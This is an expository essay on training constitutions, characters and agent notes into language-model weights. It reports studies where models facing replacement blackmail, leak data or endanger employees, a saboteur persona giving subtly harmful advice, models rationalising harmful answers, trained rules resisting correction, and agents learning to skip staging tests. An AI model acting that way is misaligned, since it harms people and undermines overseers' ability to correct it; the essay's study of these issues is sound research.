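OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is an advance on Llama 2, where more safety training led to more needless refusals. But o1 differed from the three models it was compared with in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

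A later experiment comes closer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) modelled their training on the first stage of OpenAI's method, finetuning two Qwen models on conversations and reasoning that followed a written specification. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3-32B.

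A model that recalls its rules in its chain of thought puts them back into its context, where an engineer can see which rule it applied. But the recalled text is the model's reconstruction, so it may differ from the original, and an engineer can't correct it by editing a file. The essay *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that the method can prevent a problem such as deception only as far as the written rules forbid it.

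### Distilling a character

*Character training* aims to shape an assistant's manner and values in all its conversations, including the many that no safety rule covers. AI companies had used it for some time before Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote 11 *constitutions*, each describing a character in about ten first-person statements. The characters include a humorous assistant, a loving one, one that puts human flourishing first, and a saboteur that gives subtly harmful advice.

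The first stage is distillation. The teacher, a large model called GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, a smaller Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, answers the same requests without the constitution. Training then uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO) to make the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's. Meta and OpenAI used a reward model to discard weak answers, whereas this method uses the student's answers as negative examples.

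In the second stage, the distilled model writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values. It also generates 2,000 conversations, writing both sides. The researchers then finetune the model on all 12,000 texts.

This stage is meant to add detail that the constitution lacks. For example, a Llama model with the "nonchalant" character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model is therefore trained partly on text that the developer didn't write and, given the volume, probably hasn't read.

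Maiya and colleagues tested how well the characters held up by adding instructions to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had produced each answer. Characters that existed only in a system prompt were the easiest to break. *Activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The trained characters did best on average. This makes sense because a prompted model has conflicting instructions in its context, while a trained one is only told to answer as its real self, which training has changed.

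In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual assistant style, and the trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 means the classifier always identified the right character, models trained with distillation alone scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and models that also went through the second stage scored between 0.86 and 0.95.

Maiya and colleagues found little effect on general ability except with the saboteur, whose training data included subtly wrong answers. But their figures also show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 48 with both the loving and the flourishing characters. All the students had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

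### Training from constitutions in 2026

Anthropic now publishes a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of how this works, using tests in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

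The researchers first finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, keeping only those in which the model had behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about its role, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

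The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so its actions can't explain the difference. With the instruction, its answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. The student learned from that discussion as well as from the actions.

Conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice worked even better. Training on three million tokens of these brought misbehaviour to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. In the last step of producing this data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

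Anthropic also uses synthetic document finetuning, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it rather than just learned to recite it. They still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

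Li and colleagues trained their Qwen models on documents about a specification before showing them any examples of good behaviour. In the email test, harmful actions fell to 5% and 7%, compared with 48% and 14% for the version of OpenAI's method. With enough training examples, that method matched these results on Qwen3. They also compared ways of writing the specification. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% when they added more detailed rules and to 2% when they explained the reasons for the rules.

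Training on documents works less well for rules that the later finetuning examples leave out, so a developer who wants a rule followed reliably still has to include examples of it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional seven-clause charter for assigning trading ships, then finetuned them on examples that used only five of the clauses. Their largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents.

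### Why developers want traits that are hard to remove

The main argument for training values into the weights is that this makes them harder to remove with a hostile prompt. I think the best direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to redirection. The study tests whether trained traits withstand prompts, though it doesn't use context distillation.

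The researchers put different persona instructions before health and mental health questions and compared the model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary RL. The table shows average scores for good behaviour.

| Instruction in the prompt | Ordinary RL | RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give forbidden mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
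| Give careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Harmful instructions did much less damage to the model with trained traits, while a helpful instruction improved both models by about the same amount. The training also made the model somewhat more cautious, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Distilling a prompt can also work better than using it. Ye and colleagues distilled a prompt for spotting harmful content into a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy was 30.7% with no prompt, 69.5% with the prompt, and 83.1% after distillation. Part of the gain probably comes from extra practice, as with their maths and game lessons.

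But further training may remove a trait that withstands hostile prompts. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. After this training, a Gemma model complied with 51% of harmful requests on one safety benchmark, up from 16%. The rate rose only to 19% when the training data left out the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat.

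Training that directly opposes a trait is even more effective. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about their charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that rate to 13%.

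Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a constitution into gpt-oss-20b using documents, context distillation and RL. They then used RL that rewarded harmful answers to requests phrased as maths problems. After 60 steps, the model with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps there was little difference between them. The constitution also affected how the model reasoned. Before 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

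Some results look more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through RL, but this RL also trained for harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues finetuned their model to give bad medical advice and found that its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's. However, the comparison model had skipped the RL stage, so heavy RL of any kind might have had this effect.

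### The difficulty of correcting a mistake

This resistance does not depend on the trained text being right. The scores from Maiya and colleagues are averages over all 11 characters, including the saboteur.

Suppose a developer's specification says the model should never discuss drug doses, and a hospital wants to use the model to help its nurses. The developer can delete the rule for this customer if it is in the prompt. But if the rule has been trained into the weights, someone has to write an instruction telling the model to set it aside, and that instruction will look a lot like a jailbreak. The better the model is at resisting jailbreaks, the more likely it is to refuse the hospital's instruction too.

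The OpenAI results don't settle whether this happens in practice. The helpful instruction asked for careful medical advice, which the training had already encouraged. An instruction that corrects a mistaken rule goes against the training, like the harmful instructions, which the trained model resisted. A better test would be to deliberately train a mistaken rule into a model and then try to correct it with a prompt.

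The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is close to this. Once RL had taught the model to give harmful answers, they put the constitution back in its prompt. In another version, they began the model's reasoning with a reminder of the constitution. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to where it had been before. The model had trained on this very text, and reading it again was not enough to undo what came after. (The harmful habit came from RL and not from distillation, and this is one fairly small model, so the result may not carry over to a mistaken rule in a distilled specification.)

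One possible answer is to make openness to correction, or *corrigibility*, part of the trained character. OpenAI's list of traits includes it, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found that it was still a relative weakness of recent models. Another answer is to teach the model the reasons along with the rules. A model that has learned that the dose rule protects people without medical training could infer that the rule doesn't apply to nurses. The email test supports this approach, but Khursheed and colleagues found that constitutions with and without reasons held up about equally badly under opposing RL.

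A company that controls the weights can still retrain the model, and the charter experiment suggests that a few hundred examples may be enough. The hospital can only write prompts, so it depends on the company to notice the mistake and fix it. Asking the model about its rules may not reveal the problem. After the 164 profit-seeking examples, the model that Baines and colleagues studied rarely followed the charter, but in conversation it still recited the clauses and endorsed them about as often as before.

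## Turning an agent's notes into training data

An agent's notes may be trained into a model without any person having read them. The agent writes the notes during or after its work, a model turns them into training examples, and a training job can run on those examples overnight. When a company trains its own rules into a model, by contrast, people have at least written and read the rules.

The route from session log to changed weights usually has five steps:

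1. Software selects some of the agent's past sessions.
2. A model reads these sessions and writes reflections, meaning facts, lessons or rules worth keeping.
3. A model turns the reflections into training examples, such as questions with answers, or demonstrations of an agent applying a lesson.
4. A training job updates an adapter or the full model.
5. The new model goes into use without the notes, which the developer may then delete.

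In context distillation, the teacher carries out the third step by responding to tasks with the reflections in its context.

### Checks along the way

Bad lessons can enter at the first step, when software selects which sessions to keep. Even if it keeps only sessions that ended well, it may include one in which an agent skipped the staging tests and happened to deploy a working change. Selection is more reliable where software can grade the outcome properly. Salesforce's *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?* describes a method in which a verifier marks every attempt at a science or coding problem before the model reflects on it, so the model can compare known successes with known failures. A teacher then uses the lessons from these reflections to train the student, which runs without them. Qwen3-8B reached 51.7% accuracy on a set of coding problems with this method, compared with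 47.9% with a similar method that kept no lessons from earlier attempts.

In the on-policy experiments by Ye and colleagues, there was no such check when the model wrote its notes. The model never saw the correct answers to the maths problems, so it could draw a lesson from a wrong solution as easily as from a right one. (In the games, it could at least see how the environment responded.) The maths prompt also told it to write a general, widely applicable insight and leave out details of the specific problem. Lessons were more useful than raw records, since they raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 75.1% to 77.4%, while putting its past solutions in its context lowered it to 70.5%. But an agent that follows the same instruction after a single afternoon with an overloaded server will write a general rule about staging tests.

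Some pipelines evaluate the notes before training on them, as Ye and colleagues did for their best results. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) applies context distillation to image-generation models and accepts a new version of the agent's accumulated experience only if it improves results on held-out tasks. This evaluation measures whether the whole collection helps on average, so a false item can get through if the rest is useful. The staging note might even raise the score if the evaluation rewards speed, since skipping the tests saves time and most changes work anyway.

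The third step can also remove the evidence of where a lesson came from. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) has a model rewrite its reasoning to remove references to the notes it followed but keep the rationale. Without this rewriting, a student trained on the reasoning would refer to notes it can't see, much as Llama 2 cited its "programming rules". But an engineer who reads the rewritten example finds an argument for skipping the tests and no mention of the note it came from.

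The training loss measures how well the model is learning the examples, not whether they are true. Keeping the notes after training takes little storage and lets an engineer search them for the source of a strange behavior.

### Nightly consolidation

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on simulated software projects. They imagine an assistant that keeps the day's work in its context and trains on it overnight, so it can start the next morning with an empty context.

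Dennis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten long conversations about software development, each with three follow-up conversations on the same project. The model then read the transcripts in three separate passes and listed the facts worth remembering, about 920 per project. For each fact, it wrote 20 short user-assistant exchanges with varied wording. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on these exchanges, about 18,000 per project.

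They compared this with repeated compaction. In each of three rounds, a model summarised the context to a sixth of its length, and they added a follow-up conversation to the summary. All 1,146 test questions were about the ten original conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | User preferences (184 questions) | Corrected errors (154) | Project facts (808) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
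| No context, no training | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Three rounds of summarising | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained adapter, no context | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Original conversation in context | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The adapter closed 87% of the gap between the 11.8% floor and the 90.1% ceiling. Most of the loss in accuracy from summarising came in the first round, which left accuracy at 43.2%.

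This is good evidence that a small adapter can hold many details of a project, but weaker evidence that weights are a better place for them than a file. The model that listed the facts read every conversation in full, while the summariser worked from its own previous summary, so some of the advantage may come from the list of facts rather than the training. Dennis and colleagues didn't test a fairer comparison, in which the untrained model could search a file of the same 920 facts.

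In each cycle, they also trained a new adapter from scratch on facts from all the conversations so far. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% over the three cycles, but the experiment can't show whether errors would accumulate if each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights.

The questions test whether the model reproduces the notes, and the notes can be wrong. According to one published example of a corrected error, `hmac.new()`, a function for authenticating messages, does not exist in Python's standard library, and programmers should use `hmac.digest()` instead. Python has both. The same claim is also among the example facts for the test, so a model could earn credit for repeating it. The harm is small because the recommended function works. But Sonnet 4 generated the conversations, extracted the facts, wrote the training exchanges and judged the answers, and none of these steps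 corrected the error.

Even the usual warning sign of overtraining was unreliable. The average loss on the test questions was lowest after three passes through the training data and had roughly doubled by the twelfth, which normally means that a model is memorising its examples and getting worse at everything else. Yet accuracy kept improving until the eighth pass. A small share of tokens, to which the model gave almost no probability, had pulled the average up. (Dennis and colleagues chose eight passes by looking at accuracy on the test questions themselves, which slightly flatters the final result.)

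Training took about 1.5 hours per project on a data-centre GPU and 8.2 hours on a consumer one. Dennis and colleagues estimate the full cost at about $5 per user per night on rented hardware. They didn't measure how the adapter affects the model's general ability or its refusal of harmful requests, and they recommend auditing each adapter before deployment.

### Learning from a record of attempts

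Recalling facts about a project is different from working well on it. An agent's session logs record its actions, but many of those are mistakes, and it isn't obvious how to train on the logs.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, let an agent attempt the same task several times with its earlier attempts in its context. The record for one task typically came to between 60 and 600 turns and more than 80,000 tokens. Their method, Experience Distillation, then works as follows:

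1. A model condenses the record into a shorter account of what happened.
2. The teacher reads this account and goes back through the original log. At each recorded point, it writes what it would do now.
3. The student learns to make the same decisions from the log up to that point, without the account.

The loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(a'_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

where $h_t$ is the log up to step $t$ and $a'_t$ is the teacher's new decision there. This is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, because the teacher's own uncertainty doesn't depend on the student.

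The table shows the percentage of 749 software tasks that the model solved on the first attempt and its average score in six text adventure games.

| | Software tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Finetuned directly on the logs | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| Experience in context | 76.4 | 45.6 |

On the software tasks, Experience Distillation kept 64.8% of the gain from having the experience in context, and direct finetuning kept 3.8%. In the games, the figures were 93.4% and −2.6%. A likely reason for the gap is that finetuning on the logs trains the model to repeat failed attempts along with successful ones, while the teacher has the outcome of each attempt in its context.

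These tests used the same tasks that the experience came from. On 494 new software tasks, the distilled model solved 8.8%, up from 4.6% before training. That nearly doubles a low score, but the result suggests that most of what the model learned was specific to problems the agent had already worked on.

The method needs fewer attempts because it never runs the teacher's new decisions. PPO, a standard RL method, solved only 17.7% of the software tasks after 9.6 times as many attempts. But nobody finds out whether the new decisions work, because the log contains only the responses to what the agent originally did. If the agent ran the staging tests and the teacher now chooses to skip them, there is no record of what would have happened next.

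Gou and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation in two of the games, where it kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the in-context gain, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for their own method. They suggest that a student without the experience rarely reaches the situations where the experience would help, so the teacher has no chance to demonstrate the right decision. Ye and colleagues had good results with on-policy training, but their games lasted at most five turns. Gou and colleagues' on-policy version also used reverse KL, which Cho and colleagues found slow at teaching outputs to which the student assigns low probability.

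### Rewarding a model for useful training data

Dennis and colleagues used a fixed prompt to produce their training examples, whereas Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better ones. In SEAL, their method, the model reads a passage and writes several candidate sets of training text, called *self-edits*. For a factual passage, a self-edit is a list of the passage's implications. SEAL trains a temporary adapter on each candidate and then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. It then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best score.

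Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any RL raised it to 39.7%, and using implications it wrote after two rounds of RL on 50 passages raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from implications by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the researchers trained on 200 passages at once, accuracy was 43.8% with SEAL and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's text.

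Of the methods here, SEAL checks its training data most directly, because it trains on each candidate and measures the result. The check covers only the questions asked, so a self-edit could include a false implication and still score best if it doesn't make those answers wrong. The passages came with reference questions and answers, which an agent's notes normally lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. But a model that misread the passage would probably write questions that don't expose the misreading.

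Using an agent's notes poses a further difficulty because the reward is valid only if the source is right. Questions based on the staging note would reward the model for learning that the tests are unreliable.

Computing each reward also requires training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another without protection against forgetting, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model. Both that study and SEAL limit self-edits to training data and training settings.

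### Several rounds of training

An agent keeps producing notes as it works, so the pipeline has to run more than once. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran it for three rounds in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026), with agents that answer research questions using web search and other tools. In each round, the current model worked through questions, and either DeepSeek-V4 or the model itself wrote notes on the sessions. The current model, with those notes in its context, then taught a student, which became the current model in the next round.

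The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding answers on websites. It scored 16.6% before training. "All at once" means the teacher had the same notes throughout a session, and "step by step" means a model picked the relevant notes before each decision.

| Author of the notes | How the teacher got them | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All at once | Off-policy | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
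| Qwen3-4B | Step by step | Off-policy | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Off-policy | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | On-policy | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Off-policy | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | On-policy | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

All six models improved after the first round, but by the third round two of them were worse than if they had never trained on notes.

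Chen and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is notes that are too specific. In a sample of notes that preserved details of particular sessions, 74.4% contained web addresses or domains and 57.3% contained concrete numbers. Models trained on such notes improved in the first round, then fell below their starting point. The gains lasted better when the notes stated general strategies.

Another cause is giving the teacher all the notes at once. Advice about when to finish is useful at the end of a search, but a teacher that sees it from the start may tend to answer too early. After three rounds, the model from one such run answered without using any tool in 63.8% of cases, compared with none in the step-by-step version.

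The remaining cause is on-policy training. If the student has already started a useless search, the teacher can only correct individual decisions within it. After a single on-policy update, the student's sessions averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for the teacher and 2.5 for the original model.

Their remedy combines general notes, step-by-step selection and off-policy training on sessions in which the teacher succeeded. The results suggest that step-by-step selection accounts for most of the benefit. When the teacher had all the notes at once, off-policy training ended at 12.8%, below the 19.9% for on-policy training. With step-by-step selection, on-policy training lost only 3.5 points over the three rounds and stayed far above the original model. The remedy prevents collapse more clearly than it produces continuing improvement, since most of the gain comes in the first round. These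 results come from one kind of task and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The collapsing models also became worse at using notes. After two rounds with its own notes given all at once, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7% without notes and 9.0% with them in its context. With step-by-step selection, it scored 28.5% without notes and 31.3% with them. Wang and colleagues similarly found that putting a distilled text back in the context can hurt the student's performance. The problem is worse when distillation is repeated, because the next teacher has to learn from notes. Engineers also depend on this ability if they want to correct the agent by editing its notes.

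Repeated distillation can improve an agent's performance. Gou and colleagues ran five rounds of Experience Distillation on their six games, clearing the old experience each time, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. But every round used the same six games, so the agent could refresh what it had learned. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that adapting to new kinds of task tends to erode an agent's earlier abilities, whether the agent changes its weights, memory, skills or workflow.

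Chen and colleagues warn that a more stable method can also reinforce incorrect, biased or unsafe patterns more reliably. They recommend that developers filter the sessions, audit the notes and keep people involved. Their own filter keeps sessions in which the teacher succeeded, so a harmful shortcut that leads to right answers would pass.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

General notes last longer in training, but models are not very good at writing them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite their experience into lessons. The notes became faulty from the rewriting alone, since they stayed in text files and the weights never changed.

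In the clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 was given 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. It went through them again with the correct solutions, updating its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show that this is about its accuracy.) When it wrote its lessons from the whole set of puzzles at once, it still solved them all.

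Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of error. The model merged experiences from different types of problem. It dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so in a simulated household the agent confused the task of putting an object somewhere with the task of cleaning it first and then putting it there. When the model saw only a narrow range of problems, its lessons fitted those examples but failed on simple variations.

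The model dropped conditions more often as the memory covered more tasks. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a single memory built across all of them collected overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as separate memories built for each task. The staging note, "The tests failed this afternoon because the server was overloaded", could easily become "the staging tests are unreliable" and then, after a few more rewrites, "skip slow tests".

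Changing how the model updated its notes improved accuracy on another set of puzzles. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite existing entries, and 70.0% when it could only add entries and couldn't see the earlier ones while writing. Keeping just the raw records, with no lessons, gave 76.6%. Stronger models had the problem too. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%.

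This seems to conflict with the findings of Ye and colleagues, whose model did worse with raw records than with lessons. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' puzzles came in families, so an old solution often applied directly to a new puzzle, while the solution to one maths problem may be little help with the next. Ye and colleagues also added each new lesson to the list without rewriting the earlier ones. Both results are compatible with writing a lesson once, keeping the record it came from, and changing the lesson only if new evidence contradicts it.

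In a shopping simulation, one entry in the agent's notes made it keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought the product. Zhang and colleagues deleted that entry, and the success rate went up. Lessons can be fixed this way only while they are still text. No study here trained a model on notes that another model had rewritten many times, so it is not known how much of the damage from rewriting would reach the weights.

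### Commercial use

A few companies have begun to train models on their customers' accumulated work. The most prominent is Engram (2026), which announced $98 million in funding in June. According to the announcement, Microsoft was working with Engram to test Engram's models in Microsoft 365, Notion was testing them in its custom agents, and the legal AI company Harvey was working with Engram on memory for law firms. Engram says that its models match or outperform the best general models with up to 100 times fewer tokens, because they don't have to reread the same documents for every question. Notion's co-founder described a more modest result, with quality close to that of the best models for about a tenth of the tokens.

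Two of Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain its method in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. Engram trains a separate model on each team's documents and conversations with agents, usually by adding adapters. It mostly uses open models because it needs access to the weights. Its training methods include supervised finetuning, RL and on-policy distillation.

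Biderman says that Engram filters its training data as little as possible. He compares this to people, who see a lot of rubbish on TikTok and still behave normally. The experiments by Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt the comparison, because small changes in which notes the teacher saw determined whether the model improved or collapsed. Biderman also calls the choice of what to put in the weights an unsolved problem and acknowledges that facts that keep changing are hard to store there. He says that training on this data without "destroying the model" is pretty hard.

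According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's research with Harvey combines memory trained into a model's weights with structured notes and document search, so an agent can still consult the original files. In August, the two companies released a test for this kind of system. The test, described in *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026), consists of an invented law firm with 9,288 files and 250 tasks that require knowledge of the firm's past work.

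The major assistants keep a user's memories outside the weights. Thomson Reuters describes the built-in memory of ChatGPT and Claude as a layer in front of the assistant. Dennis and colleagues, who want this to change, agree that commercial assistants overwhelmingly do not update their weights for individual users.

Harvey takes the same approach in its own product while it explores trained memory with Engram. In *Your Preferences, Committed to Memory*, Harvey promises never to train AI models on the memories its assistant saves. When the assistant saves a memory, it shows the lawyer exactly what it has stored, and the lawyer can edit or delete it afterwards.

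## Sleep-like consolidation

Training a model on new material can erase what it learned before, and several of the methods above cause the model to lose some of its earlier abilities. Sleep-like consolidation is meant to prevent this loss and is based on a theory of how brains avoid it.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out the theory in 1995, in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns fast and stores individual episodes. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and holds general knowledge. The hippocampus replays its episodes to the neocortex many times, in between other experiences, and the neocortex changes a little each time. This lets the neocortex absorb new knowledge without overwriting what it already holds.

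A toy model with two weights shows why the mixing matters. It gives a score for running the tests before a deployment:

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 for every deployment, and $x_2$ is 1 only when the staging server is overloaded. The model starts with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, so the score is always 1 and the model always runs the tests. Suppose it trains only on the bad afternoon, where both inputs are 1 and the target is 0. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally and ends at $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=-0.5$. The score for an overloaded server is now 0, but the score for an ordinary deployment has dropped to 0.5. If training alternates between the bad afternoon and ordinary deployments, the weights end at 1 and −1, and the model skips the tests only when the server is overloaded.

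Another way to get the same result is to freeze $w_1$ and train only $w_2$. This works because ordinary deployments don't activate $w_2$. Google's system relies mainly on this method.

### What the AI systems take from the theory

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) follow the biology fairly closely. They associate deep sleep with the transfer of memories from hippocampus to neocortex, which extracts general patterns instead of copying episodes, and REM sleep with linking new knowledge to old and perhaps rehearsing future situations. Their system has a phase for each kind of sleep. It also has fast and slow stores, and it clears part of the fast store after each transfer, which they compare to the brain's pruning of connections.

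Google's system lacks other parts of the 1995 theory. The hippocampus keeps a detailed record of episodes to replay, but the system's fast store is a set of weights, so the model has to generate text to train on. The system also protects old knowledge by freezing weights and adding new ones, whereas the theory relies on learning slowly and mixing new material with old.

Google's system also differs in its timing, since it sleeps after a fixed number of steps, whether or not anything worth keeping has happened. In people, according to 机器之心, chemical signals around an event can mark it as important, and the brain then replays it more often. Claude can do something similar by tagging events in its session log. Anthropic also cites the hippocampus as a model for agent memory, but its system consolidates episodes into text files.

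### How Google's system moves knowledge into slower weights

Most language models are *transformers*. Their attention layers draw information from the context, while their feedforward layers hold much of what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) proposed viewing a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. The sleep system builds on this with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. In one illustration, the fastest block updates every 1,000 steps, the next every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000.

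While the model is awake, it reads new input and the blocks update on schedule. Each update can overwrite something the block had learned, so the model goes to sleep just before a block is due to change. It stops taking input and passes the block's knowledge to the next slower one:

1. Software computes the faster block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds an *expert*, a small set of new weights, to the slower block. A router in each block decides which experts process each token.
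3. The model as it was before the update becomes the teacher. The student has the faster block's new weights and the extra expert.
4. The student trains on text that the teacher and the student generate, until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Only the new expert changes.
5. Software applies the faster block's new weights, clears the experts that the block had collected from earlier transfers, and activates the new expert in the slower block.

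This is close to context distillation, with the old state of the faster block in place of the prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's behavior without having access to that state. Unusually for distillation, the student is larger than the teacher, because it has the extra expert.

If a block updates a tenth as often as the one before it, the faster block accumulates ten experts between the slower block's updates. Their combined effect then goes into a single expert in the slower block. The slowest block has no later block to pass its experts to, so they accumulate. Engineers can include spare weights for new experts from the start and leave them switched off until they are needed.

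Matching probabilities was not enough, because the student had the knowledge but used it poorly. Behrouz and colleagues therefore added an RL step in which the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. The reward is

$$r=\gamma\,r_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{wording}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. A frozen reward model gives $r_{\text{meaning}}$, which is 1 if the two continuations mean the same and 0 otherwise. The wording score falls with the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, and is 0 beyond a set limit.

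Suppose the teacher writes "skip the tests today" and the student writes "skip the tests always". Counting words as tokens, one in four differs, so the wording score is 0.75 even though the student has dropped the condition that made the advice reasonable. The meaning score should reflect this change. But neither score measures whether the teacher was right, so a student that copies a mistaken teacher exactly gets a perfect score on both.

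The staging note may go through several such transfers before it reaches the slowest block. It can influence the first transfer as text in the context, but later transfers work from the model's behaviour once that text is gone. If the generated text never includes a case with a working server, the "only when overloaded" condition may be lost at any of these steps. This is a prediction from the design, and Behrouz and colleagues didn't test it.

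### Dreaming as a source of training data

The second phase of sleep extends SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues' method for training a model to write useful training text. Given some material in its context, the model generates several texts, or "dreams". For each token, the router also picks an expert at random, to bring in unrelated knowledge and perhaps reveal connections the model would otherwise miss.

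Software then scores each dream by the gradient it would produce, keeps those with the highest scores, and adds a few others at random for variety. As in SEAL, a temporary copy of the model trains on each selected dream, and RL rewards the model for dreams that raised the copy's test score.

Text to which a model assigns low probability tends to produce a larger gradient, as in the earlier calculation for the word "unreliable". Scoring by gradient may therefore favour surprising claims, whether new facts or mistakes. The reward filters out only the mistakes that the test exposes.

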